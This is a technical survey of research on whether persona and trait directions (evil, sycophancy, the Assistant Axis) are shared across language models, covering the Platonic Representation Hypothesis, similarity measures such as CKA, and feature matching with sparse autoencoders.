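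The prompt format also made a large difference. The researchers extracted the evil vector from the final checkpoint using three formats (descriptions of Alex, dialogues and short stories). Every pair of these vectors had a cosine below 0.5, yet each vector also raised evil scores in the other two formats. Replacing the judge with DeepSeek-V4-Flash hardly mattered, since the vectors for the same trait still had cosines of at least 0.93.

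### What "replicates" means for Apertus-8B

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the study from scratch in Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with a different tokenizer, training data and training recipe. They report finding much the same pattern.

| | OLMo-3-7B | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | 17, from 4.2 billion tokens | 15, from 210 billion tokens |
| First usable vectors | about 0.22% of pretraining | 1.4%, the earliest checkpoint available |
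| Humour | barely steerable by the end | easier to steer |
| Early evil vectors in the finished assistant | effective | nearly ineffective before 13 trillion tokens |
| Sadism in evil continuations | increases | increases |
| Indirectness in sycophantic continuations | decreases | no matching decrease |

The researchers extracted every Apertus vector from Apertus's own activations and never used a vector from one model to steer the other. The replication is therefore evidence that the method transfers between models, but it does not test whether the directions do. It also provides little evidence about whether the traits' directions relate to each other in the same way in both models, because four traits give only six pairs to compare, and the researchers compared how the traits developed, not the cosines among them.

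The 0.22% figure has not been replicated either. By its first available checkpoint, Apertus had been trained on about 16 times as many tokens as OLMo-3 had when its vectors appeared, so the Apertus result can show only that the vectors existed by that checkpoint.

### Gemma before and after post-training

Lu and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B. When the base model read the post-trained model's role-play responses, it gave nearly the same components, with cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 for the top three. Raw cosines are meaningful here because post-training started from the base model's weights.

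But the base model never had to generate text as a bard or a consultant, so it is unclear whether it would arrange the characters similarly if it did.

Lu and colleagues also found that the two vectors for any given role had a cosine above 0.99. This is less impressive than it looks because role vectors include whatever all the responses have in common, so vectors for two different roles might have a high cosine too.

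Their steering experiment avoids part of this problem, because the base models wrote their own text. The researchers extracted the Assistant Axis from the finished versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then added it to the base versions as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant made both models write more often as therapists, consultants and other helpers, and less often about religious purposes. When the opening began a self-description, both mentioned more agreeable traits, such as friendliness or kindness. Gemma also mentioned fewer outgoing and anxious traits, while Llama mentioned fewer creative and curious ones. The axis therefore already had a similar, but not identical, meaning in both base models.

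### The structure in people's descriptions

If persona geometry comes from human text, it should follow the way people describe character. Geng and colleagues tested this in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, using ratings of 2,000 fictional characters by about 3.4 million volunteers. They measured how well the model matched people both overall and for each trait. For each trait, they correlated its similarities to all the other traits in the model with the same similarities in the human ratings. The median correlation was 0.80.

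Traits with clear behavioural signs, such as empath–psychopath, matched best. The worst matches included Coke–Pepsi and Greek–Roman, scales that fans of fiction use but that are uninformative for most characters. A system that learned from people's descriptions would show this pattern, because it would learn little from vague ones.

The vectors also seem to track how characters talk more than what they are like. Little John's blunt lines gave him a cold, self-interested profile in the model, though people rate him as a warm companion. The same measurement might wrongly give a warm profile to an assistant that speaks kindly but behaves badly.

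These results, which come from a single model, make human language a plausible source of Qwen's trait structure, but they do not show that Qwen learned it directly from people. A chatbot describing a villain repeats associations it learned from human writing, so a model trained on chatbot text could acquire much the same structure second-hand.

### Learning from other assistants

Models may instead be similar because they learned from one another's writing. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, text by and about chatbots has spread across the web, and developers use existing models to write training data for new ones. Marks and colleagues briefly suggest that information about earlier AI systems gradually builds up a concept of an AI assistant, which later systems can reuse. This explanation is compatible with persona selection, because a chatbot is one more character in the data, but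 it competes with the claim that models are similar because they all learned from people.

The early appearance of persona vectors does not help decide between the two. OLMo-3 and Apertus both date from 2025. If chatbot text was spread throughout their training data, they could have been trained on plenty of it by the time the first vectors appeared.

A small amount of such text can matter, at least when developers add it deliberately. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wrote a constitution stating the values they wanted and had a Qwen model write short first-person reflections based on it. They inserted these into about 10% of the pretraining documents, which added only 0.55% more tokens. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. The reflections appeared throughout pretraining for some models, only near the end for others,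 and not at all for the rest. All the models received the same post-training.

When they faced moral dilemmas, the models that saw the reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others put learning and creativity first. But the researchers placed a special marker before each reflection, and the same marker precedes the finished assistant's replies. Ordinary chatbot text on the web has no such marker, so it probably has a weaker effect. Minder and colleagues also found that the benefits shrank when the post-training data did not match the character in the reflections.

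*Open Character Training* (2025), which covers fine-tuning assistants on a written constitution, cites earlier work in which persona features spread between models through synthetic data that seemed unrelated to those features. Those models came from the same pretraining checkpoint. Companies that pretrain their own models don't share a checkpoint, so one company's assistant would more likely influence another's through visible features of its writing, such as tone, opinions and refusals.

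### A laboratory that trains its own character

Suppose a company removes chatbot text from its data and then trains an assistant with an unusual character. If human text causes the similarity between models, the wider arrangement of characters should remain. Bards would still be far from auditors, and cruelty would still be close to rudeness. The company's choices would mainly determine where its assistant sits among these characters. An outsider could learn the arrangement from an open model, but would not know the assistant's position in it.

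If the similarity comes from other assistants' outputs, it should be strongest around the Assistant, and that is the part most likely to change in this company's model. The Assistant Axis would be especially likely to change because the default Assistant defines one end of it. If a company kept the chatbot text, its assistant might instead drift towards the common type despite the company's own training.

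The results from the three models that Lu and colleagues measured fit both explanations. The models are most similar on the component that separates Assistant-like roles from fantastical ones, and "generalist" is among the roles closest to the default Assistant in all three. Shared chatbot text could produce this similarity, as could the large difference between consultants and ghosts in human writing, or both together.

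The human-text explanation is also weaker if companies write their characters into the pretraining data. Marks and colleagues favour adding stories about admirable AI systems, particularly stories that show traits rare in fiction, such as comfort with being turned off. They describe Anthropic's constitution for Claude as partly an attempt to create a new archetype. If two companies did this with different characters, their training text would be less similar.

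Minder and colleagues have released their models and pretraining checkpoints, so researchers could test part of this. They could extract a few hundred role vectors from both the model that saw the reflections throughout pretraining and the one that never saw them, then compare the similarities between every pair of roles in each model. If only the default assistant had moved, a company could give its assistant a new character without changing the rest of the geometry. If the similarities among other roles, such as pirate, auditor and toddler, had changed too, a map from an open model would be a poor guide to the model of any company that writes its own character into pretraining.

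## The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and its recalibration

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is broader than any explanation based on persona data. It holds that networks with different training come to represent the world in similar ways, and that their representations become more similar as the networks become more capable. If it applies to personas, a strong closed model should resemble the measured open models at least as much as those models resemble each other. Most of the dispute over the hypothesis has been about how to measure similarity.

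### The 2024 hypothesis and its evidence

Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, so networks that learn enough from either should represent that world in similar ways.

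Huh and colleagues' main experiment used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. A vision model processed each image and a language model read its caption. They then checked whether images that were close together in the vision model had captions that were close together in the language model. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence between networks' representations. Few representations work well for many tasks at once, so training on more tasks leaves networks with fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to find a good representation if there is one. Networks also tend to settle on simple solutions. These pressures apply most clearly to facts about the world that any capable model needs. They constrain an assistant's character less, because two companies can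 build equally capable assistants with different personalities.

Huh and colleagues also analysed idealised networks that learn which observations tend to occur together. These networks reach global agreement, meaning they agree on the distances between all their inputs. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the evidence from real models was about local agreement, meaning whether an input has the same nearest neighbours in two models.

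### Two measures of similarity

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap measures local agreement. For each of n inputs, the researcher lists the k nearest other inputs in each model, works out what share of them appear on both lists, and averages over the inputs:

overlap = (1/n) · Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here N_A(i) is the set of the k inputs nearest to input i in model A. Huh and colleagues used k = 10. With n inputs, two unrelated models would overlap by about k/(n − 1), which is just under 1% for k = 10 and n = 1,024.

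Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures global agreement. Let X be a matrix that holds model A's activations, one row per input, after subtracting the average row, and let Y be the same for model B. Then:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. An equivalent method is to make a table for each model of the dot products between every pair of inputs, then take the cosine similarity between the two tables. Rotating a model's activations leaves its table unchanged, but stretching them unevenly does not. In the earlier example of the pirate, the auditor and the toddler, models A and B have a CKA of 1, while A and C have a CKA of 0.39.

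Real vision and language models share few neighbours. Using photographs from another captioned dataset and k = 10, Shi and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.091 with 256 images and 0.0085 with 16,384. These are about 2 and 14 times the chance level, so the models do have something in common. The overlap falls partly because the ten nearest images in a larger set are closer together, so the test depends on finer distinctions. Between copies of Pythia-410M, a small language model, trained from different random starting points, the overlap barely changed with the size of the set.

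### How size inflates the scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers compute the scores. One problem is width. When vectors have far more dimensions than there are inputs, random vectors are almost at right angles and have almost the same length. The table of their dot products then has large numbers on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere. Two unrelated models therefore have nearly the same table, and their CKA approaches 1 as the width grows. Larger models are usually wider, so their scores can increase even if they have not become more alike.

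Shi and colleagues give a formula for the CKA expected by chance:

chance CKA = √(r_A · r_B) / (n − 1)

The effective dimension r is roughly the number of directions over which a model's activations spread. With 1,024 inputs, two models with an effective dimension of 200 would have a CKA of 0.20 by chance, and two with an effective dimension of 600 would have 0.59.

The other problem is the choice of layer. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs to compare, while two 48-layer models have 2,304. The highest of a set of noisy scores tends to rise with the number of scores, so this method favours deeper models.

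Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling. They keep one model's activations in place, randomly reassign the other's to different inputs, and recompute the score. After a few hundred shuffles they take a threshold τ that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is:

s_cal = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5, but 0.56 if the threshold is 0.1. When the reported score is the best over all layers, the recalibration applies each shuffle to every layer and searches for the best pair again, so that the threshold accounts for the advantage of having more layers to search.

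They then repeated the original experiment on 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | What it compares | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | the ten nearest inputs | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | the hundred nearest inputs | 0.79 | 0.79 |
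| Linear CKA | all dot products | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | all dot products, with a formula that subtracts chance similarity | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs) | positions after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |

After recalibration, local agreement still increased with capability almost as much as before. Most of the growth in global agreement disappeared, leaving no clear increase with capability, though all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both local and global measures.

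Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. Even locally, the models matched in which inputs were close but not in how close they were. Scores on a version of CKA that counts only very close inputs were indistinguishable from chance for most pairs of models.

A high level of agreement between models supports persona transfer between models like the ones measured. The extrapolation to a much stronger frontier model also relies on agreement growing as models get stronger, because that growth is the reason to expect the stronger model to be at least as similar. Without it, the extrapolation is weaker.

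### Can calibration remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues argue that the global trend may have disappeared because of how the best-layer score is calibrated. Neighbour overlap has the same chance level at every layer, but CKA's chance level depends on the layer's effective dimension. The raw score comes from the best-matching pair of layers, while the threshold depends on the pair with the highest chance level, which can be a different pair.

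Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, so its calibrated score is 0.375. A larger model has a best score of 0.60, but one of its other layers has such a high effective dimension that the threshold rises to 0.45, so its calibrated score is only 0.27. If the layer that produced the 0.60 has its own threshold of 0.20, calibrating that layer alone would give 0.50, and similarity would increase with model size.

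Shi and colleagues tested this in four families of language models, again comparing each with vision models. The numbers are rank correlations between a language model's size and its best-layer CKA.

| Family | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared or reversed in the three families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. It remained in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster. When CKA was calibrated at the middle or last layer instead of the best one, the trend kept its sign in all four families.

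This is good evidence that the best-layer method can hide a trend, but weaker evidence that global convergence is real. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. The results also depend on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling each activation to the same length. Without the clipping, the middle-layer trend in BLOOMZ reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap, the local measure whose trend had held up well after calibration.

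The two groups disagree about the version of CKA that already subtracts chance similarity. Gröger and colleagues found that its trend vanished after calibration, while Shi and colleagues found that it moved by 0.06 at most. The results may differ because Gröger and colleagues pooled models from different families, while Shi and colleagues measured the trend within each family. Whether global agreement grows with capability remains an open question.

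### Which inputs are related, and how far apart they are

Neighbour overlap is a local measure that depends only on which inputs are close, while CKA is a global measure that depends on numerical values. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues therefore changed two things at once. Separating the two required a global measure that does not depend on distances.

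You et al. used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs into one network. Two models match if their trees link the same pairs of inputs, even if the links differ in length. After calibration, the overlap between trees was significant for all 204 pairs of models and generally increased with capability, as neighbour overlap did. They conclude that models converge globally on which inputs are related.

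They then gave each shared link a weight that falls as its lengths in the two models diverge. At a moderate setting, a 10% difference in length reduces the weight to about 0.39. With these weights, neighbour overlap fell to 39% of its original value and tree overlap to 35%. Some fall was inevitable because the weights can only lower the score. But overlap also rose less steeply with model capability as the weighting became stricter, which suggests that distances converge less than relationships do.

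The tree results are only weak evidence that global agreement grows with model size. Every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, so it repeats a lot of local information. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two models shared. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement increased with model size.

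The vision and language models differ in which inputs they place far apart, not just in how they scale the distances. If they put all distances in the same order and only stretched the scale differently, every nearest neighbour would be unchanged but CKA would still be lower. Shi and colleagues tested this by fitting the best stretch that kept the distances in order. It explained only about 0.1% more of the difference than a straight-line fit did.

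### Agreement between language models

Comparing a vision model with a language model is a demanding test of representational convergence, since one processes images and the other text. Persona transfer involves two language models, which process the same kind of input and learn from overlapping data, so one would expect their representations to be more similar.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) compared 23 language models from five families, with up to 32 billion parameters. For each of 1,456 English words, they estimated the direction in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They compared the angles between these directions across models, using a version of CKA with a chance level of zero.

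Agreement between models from different families rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 after shuffling the words. Agreement was 0.64 for the vectors that the models use to score words at the output, so the intermediate layers add to the similarity. Murphy and Brostow compared layers at fixed depths, so choosing the best layer cannot explain these strong global results.

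They also fitted maps between models. For steering, a rotation was 92% as effective as the best unrestricted linear map. This matters because a rotation preserves every angle, which a general linear map may not do. Within families, agreement increased with model size up to about one billion parameters and then levelled off. If that pattern continues, a frontier model would be about as similar to the measured models as they are to each other.

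Each of these directions stands for one common word that every model must be able to produce. A character doesn't correspond to a single output word but affects thousands of them, so two models could match closely in how they represent "elephant" and "dog" but differ in how they arrange villains and consultants.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, are more sceptical. They compared instruction-tuned language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. As a baseline, they measured the same architectures with random weights, before any training. The untrained models were more alike than the trained ones:

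| | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 5 | 0.592 | 0.435 |

Width cannot explain the second row, since chance overlap with five neighbours among 800 problems is only 0.6%. A plausible explanation is that an untrained transformer roughly averages the random vectors of the words in a text, so texts that share many words end up close together in any such network. Gröger and colleagues found no calibrated similarity between unrelated random networks, but their inputs were random numbers, so shared words could not have produced any.

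Shuffling does not correct for similarity due to shared words, because it breaks every connection between the two models' inputs, including the shared words. It can therefore show only that two models are more alike than unrelated ones. An untrained network is a second baseline that is harder to beat.

The size of the difference is uncertain, though. Elsewhere in the paper, Usama and Chang report a CKA between trained models of 0.830 on easy problems and 0.897 on hard ones, with neighbour overlaps of 0.584 and 0.645. They do not reconcile these with the lower figures in the table. If the higher figures are right, trained models would be about as similar to each other as untrained models are. Either way, a high raw score between two trained models is weak evidence of what training gave them in common.

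Usama and Chang also report that agreement drops sharply late in the network. They split each model at the layer where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Such a drop would count against persona transfer, because the layers that Lu and colleagues capped in Qwen and Llama start about 70% of the way through. But it needs independent confirmation, because another comparison in the same paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, and Murphy and Brostow found that agreement rose with depth.

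Their last experiment bears on whether models use the information they share. A probe trained to predict one model's correct answers was 66% accurate on other models, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate. Removing the relevant directions changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. Since the probe barely worked, the experiment is weak evidence about shared information in general, but it is another reason to test a persona direction by steering.

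### A persona axis depends on distant roles

The first principal component of a set of role vectors, and the Assistant Axis that roughly follows it, are global properties. They depend mostly on the roles furthest apart, such as ghosts and consultants. In two models that agree only locally, a ghost will be close to other spirits and a consultant to other advisers, but the distance between the two groups may differ.

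For example, model D places four roles on a line, and model E bends that line into most of a square.

| Role | Model D | Model E | Nearest neighbour in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost | 0 | (0, 0) | Bard |
| Bard | 1 | (1, 0) | Ghost |
| Teacher | 2.3 | (1, 1.3) | Consultant |
| Consultant | 3.5 | (−0.2, 1.3) | Teacher |

Each role has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap with k = 1 is perfect. The minimum spanning trees also link the same pairs. Yet the ghost and the consultant are 3.5 apart in model D and only 1.3 apart in model E. If the consultant were the default Assistant and the ghost a harmful character, no two roles would be further apart in model D, but in model E they would be about as close as the bard and the teacher.

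In model E, the first component accounts for 59% of the variance instead of 100%. The roles' positions along it still have a correlation of 0.90 with those in model D, because both models separate the ghost and the bard from the other two. Comparing the models on one component therefore misses most of the change. CKA, at 0.68, reflects more of it, and the correlation between the six distances in each model is only 0.54. The same caution applies to the correlation above 0.92 that Lu and colleagues found for the first role component in Gemma, Qwen and Llama. It is direct evidence that the three models order roles similarly along their main axis, but it doesn't show how large the spread along that axis is compared with the spread in other directions.

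With more roles, the axis itself can change. Suppose 100 roles form 50 tight pairs along a line. Rearranging the pairs at random leaves every role's nearest neighbour the same, but the correlation between the old and new positions would be around zero. In real models, nearby roles share neighbours, particularly when ten are counted for each role, and this limits how freely distant groups can move. But a role's neighbours differ considerably between real models, so the limit is loose.

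The experiments in this debate used captioned images and videos, reasoning problems and single words as inputs. Their results make it more plausible that persona structure converges, but none of the experiments used persona prompts or trait vectors, so they didn't measure whether it does.

Some of the problems they uncovered are also smaller for role vectors. These vectors have thousands of entries but vary along few directions. The number of components that Lu and colleagues needed to explain 70% of the variance implies an effective dimension of at most about 8 in Gemma, 16 in Qwen and 39 in Llama. If those figures held for a shared list of 275 roles, the chance CKA between any two of the models would be below 0.10. Lu and colleagues also took their role vectors from the middle layer, so their results did not benefit from a search for the best-matching layers.

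The result for untrained models is more troubling, because the three models' role-play responses probably share a lot of wording. A researcher could test for this by running those responses through a transformer with random weights and computing the loadings. This would be a stricter control than a table of word counts, since the random network has the same architecture as the trained ones.

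## Matching features between separately trained networks

Similarity scores such as CKA compare two models' activation spaces as a whole, without identifying what the models have in common. For a more detailed comparison, researchers can take individual features from one model and look for their counterparts in the other. If this worked for personas, they could check whether two models have a feature for flattery, and whether it has the same neighbours in each. So far, researchers have tried feature matching with single neurons, with small networks that learn algebra, and with features from sparse autoencoders.

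### Neurons in five copies of GPT-2

Neurons, the individual units in a network's layers, are the simplest candidates for features. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for matching neurons in five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's initial weights. They kept the architecture and training data the same to make matches as likely as possible.

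The researchers ran 100 million tokens through the copies. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activity correlated most strongly with its own. A search through tens of thousands of candidates will always find some correlation, so they repeated the search after randomly mixing the other copy's neurons together, and subtracted the correlation this produced. They called a neuron universal if the remaining correlation averaged more than 0.5 across the other four copies.

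In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed the test for universality. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, but it was 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The universal neurons usually had a clear meaning. Some responded to words starting with a particular letter, and one responded to medical text.

The copies may have learned the same concepts despite the low share. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a concept may involve different combinations of neurons in different copies. Gurnee and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same basis vectors. A subspace is everything that can be reached by combining a few directions, like a flat plane inside a room. Two pairs of arrows can span the same plane even if no two of the four arrows point the same way.

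### Networks that learn group operations

Nobody knows the full list of features that a real language model ought to have. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) avoided this problem by training small networks on a task with a known mathematical structure. The networks learned to combine the elements of a group, for example by working out which single shuffle of five objects has the same effect as two shuffles in a row. The 120 possible shuffles form a group called S5.

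Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks solve this by multiplying matrices. A network looks up a matrix for each of the two inputs and multiplies them. For each possible answer, it multiplies the result by the inverse of that answer's matrix and adds up the diagonal entries. The sum is largest for the correct answer. Many groups have several suitable sets of matrices, and a network can use one or several of them.

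Two networks can give identical answers even if they share no nearest neighbours among their features. For example, a network can add on a five-hour clock, where 3 + 4 = 2, by putting each number n at an angle of 72n degrees and adding the angles. The sum for 3 and 4 is 216 + 288 = 504 degrees, which is 144 degrees after a full turn, the angle of 2. The network could also use 144n degrees. Then 3 is at 72 degrees and 4 is at 216, and their sum of 288 is again the angle of 2. Both versions give the right answer for every pair of numbers, but 0 is next to 1 and 4 in the first version and next to 2 and 3 in the second.

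Chughtai and colleagues trained networks of two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each. The sets of matrices that each network used explained at least 93% of the variance in its input and output weights. But the choice of sets varied across 50 seeds on S5. The networks most often used two sets, usually the same two, but some used others or more than two. One of the six available sets never appeared. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality, in which networks share a general method, and against strong universality, in which they share specific features.

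Researchers dispute whether the networks even share that method. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) also studies networks trained on S5, but it explains them with a "coset circuit" and supports this explanation with causal experiments. (A coset is one of the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one.) The dispute has less bearing on the variation between seeds, which appears in the weights whichever explanation is right. But disagreement about how a network combines the 120 shuffles in S5 is a reason to be cautious about claiming that two large language models represent a character in the same way.

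The clock task is a harder test than personas would be. Its numbers are perfectly symmetrical, so nothing in the data makes one arrangement more likely than another, whereas human writing makes arrangements that put cruelty near rudeness more likely.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on a language model's activations. It tries to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a long dictionary of directions:

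z = σ(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Here h is the activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. The list z gives the strength of every feature and is usually much longer than h, but most of its entries are zero. Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature, b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets, and the function σ sets weak or negative entries to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between h and ĥ while keeping z sparse. ReLU autoencoders do this by penalising large strengths, and TopK autoencoders keep only the k strongest features for each token.

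Features are useful because a single feature often corresponds to one recognisable concept, which is much less common for neurons. But the autoencoder isn't given a list of concepts to find. Its own weights start from a random seed, and training produces whatever dictionary reconstructs the activations well.

### Matching features between models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether features from two models are arranged the same way. They first ran the same text through both models and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity correlated with it most. This requires both models to split text into the same tokens, so they compared only models with a shared tokenizer. Each of their main comparisons was between models from the same developer's family: two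 Pythia models, three Gemma models and two Llama models.

They then discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing, pairs whose strongest tokens had no word in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. Usually about 20% of the pairs remained.

Finally, Lan and colleagues compared the directions of the remaining features with two measures. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) drops each model's directions with little variance, finds the linear combinations of the others that correlate best between the two models, and averages those correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of features in each model and computes the rank correlation between the two lists. As a baseline, they randomly re-paired the features and computed both scores again.

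For the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs, and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Both results are far above chance. However, SVCCA is unaffected by any stretching of the space, so it could not distinguish models A and C from the earlier example. RSA depends on distances, so it is closer to a test of structure transfer, and 0.195 is a weak correlation. It may be weak partly because most pairs of autoencoder directions are nearly at right angles, which leaves little real variation in distance to compare.

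Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features that respond to words on one subject. The table gives SVCCA scores for one pair of middle layers in each comparison, with the average for randomly re-paired features in brackets.

| Subject | Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.46 (0.06) |
| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Nature | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.30 (0.11) |
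| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.17) |
| People and roles | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.12) |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for countries in Gemma. A subject's score in one pair of models was a poor predictor of its score in the other. For example, the subject of people and roles had one of the two lowest scores in Pythia and the highest in Gemma.

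These groups are also the closest the study comes to personas, but the match is loose. A feature in the "people and roles" group responds to words for people in ordinary web text, and does not necessarily activate when the model itself plays a pirate. The groups are also small, with 31 features for people and roles in Pythia and 36 in Gemma.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, cite Lan and colleagues' work as showing that the spaces spanned by the features are similar even across language models. This claim is broader than the result, because the scores describe only the features that remained after filtering. Lan and colleagues conclude that parts of the feature spaces do not match.

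A more recent paper, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026), reports a much higher figure: 99.98% of the features in Mamba-130m align with a feature in Pythia-70m. Pythia uses attention, while Mamba compresses earlier text into a fixed-size summary. The researchers scored each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was. They counted a Mamba feature as aligned if its best score was above 0.35, a threshold they chose after seeing the scores. The highest score for any feature was only 0.41, so even the best pair was active together on less than half of the tokens on which either was active. Each Mamba feature also had 32,768 possible partners, so some matches could arise by chance, and the researchers had no random baseline to show how many. The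 99.98% is therefore very weak evidence of universality.

### Different seeds, different features

Matching features between models assumes that an autoencoder would learn the same features if retrained. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training pairs of autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model. Each pair used the same data in the same order and differed only in random seed.

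Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it becomes active, and a decoder direction, which the autoencoder uses to rebuild the activation. Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that finds the best overall one-to-one pairing of features, running it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

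Autoencoders trained with different seeds shared only 42% of their features on Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features each, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each. Adding more seeds increased the share of matched features slowly. With nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight.

The unshared features were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to something unrelated.

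This limits how many matches a comparison between two models can find. Two identical copies of Pythia-160M would match on only 42% of their features if researchers trained a separate autoencoder on each. If two different models matched on 35% under an equivalent rule, most of the missing 65% could be due to the autoencoders. So when a persona feature has no match in a second model, that model may not represent the persona, or its autoencoder may have divided up the same information differently, and the failed match doesn't show which.

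Dictionary size also affects matching. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), larger autoencoders found some features that smaller ones had missed and combined others. One feature for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Similarly, a small autoencoder might have separate features for pirates and rudeness, while a larger one has a single feature for rude pirates. These features have no exact match in the other autoencoder, even if both autoencoders describe the same model.

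The share of features that reappear across autoencoders also depends on the type of autoencoder. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other autoencoders contained a close match, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. With ReLU autoencoders of similar sparsity, 81% were stable and 0.3% were unstable, but the ReLU autoencoders reconstructed the activations less accurately, explaining 83% of the variance compared with 89% for TopK.

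A successful match is better evidence than a failed one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, so stable features mostly reflect something the language model learned. By contrast, Usama and Chang's raw similarity scores were higher for untrained models than for trained ones. But automatic descriptions of features still scored well on the random GPT-2, so a plausible label such as "flattery" does not guarantee that a feature would appear again.

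### When the subspace is stable but the features are not

Gerasimov and colleagues then looked at the unstable features as a group. Individual features rarely recurred across autoencoders, but the subspace the unstable features spanned in one autoencoder also accounted well for those in another. The autoencoders seem to have learned different directions within much the same subspace.

They reproduced this in an artificial example with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the eighty almost perfectly with every random seed. A feature that one autoencoder found in the plane appeared in only about a quarter of the others, because many sets of directions describe a plane about equally well.

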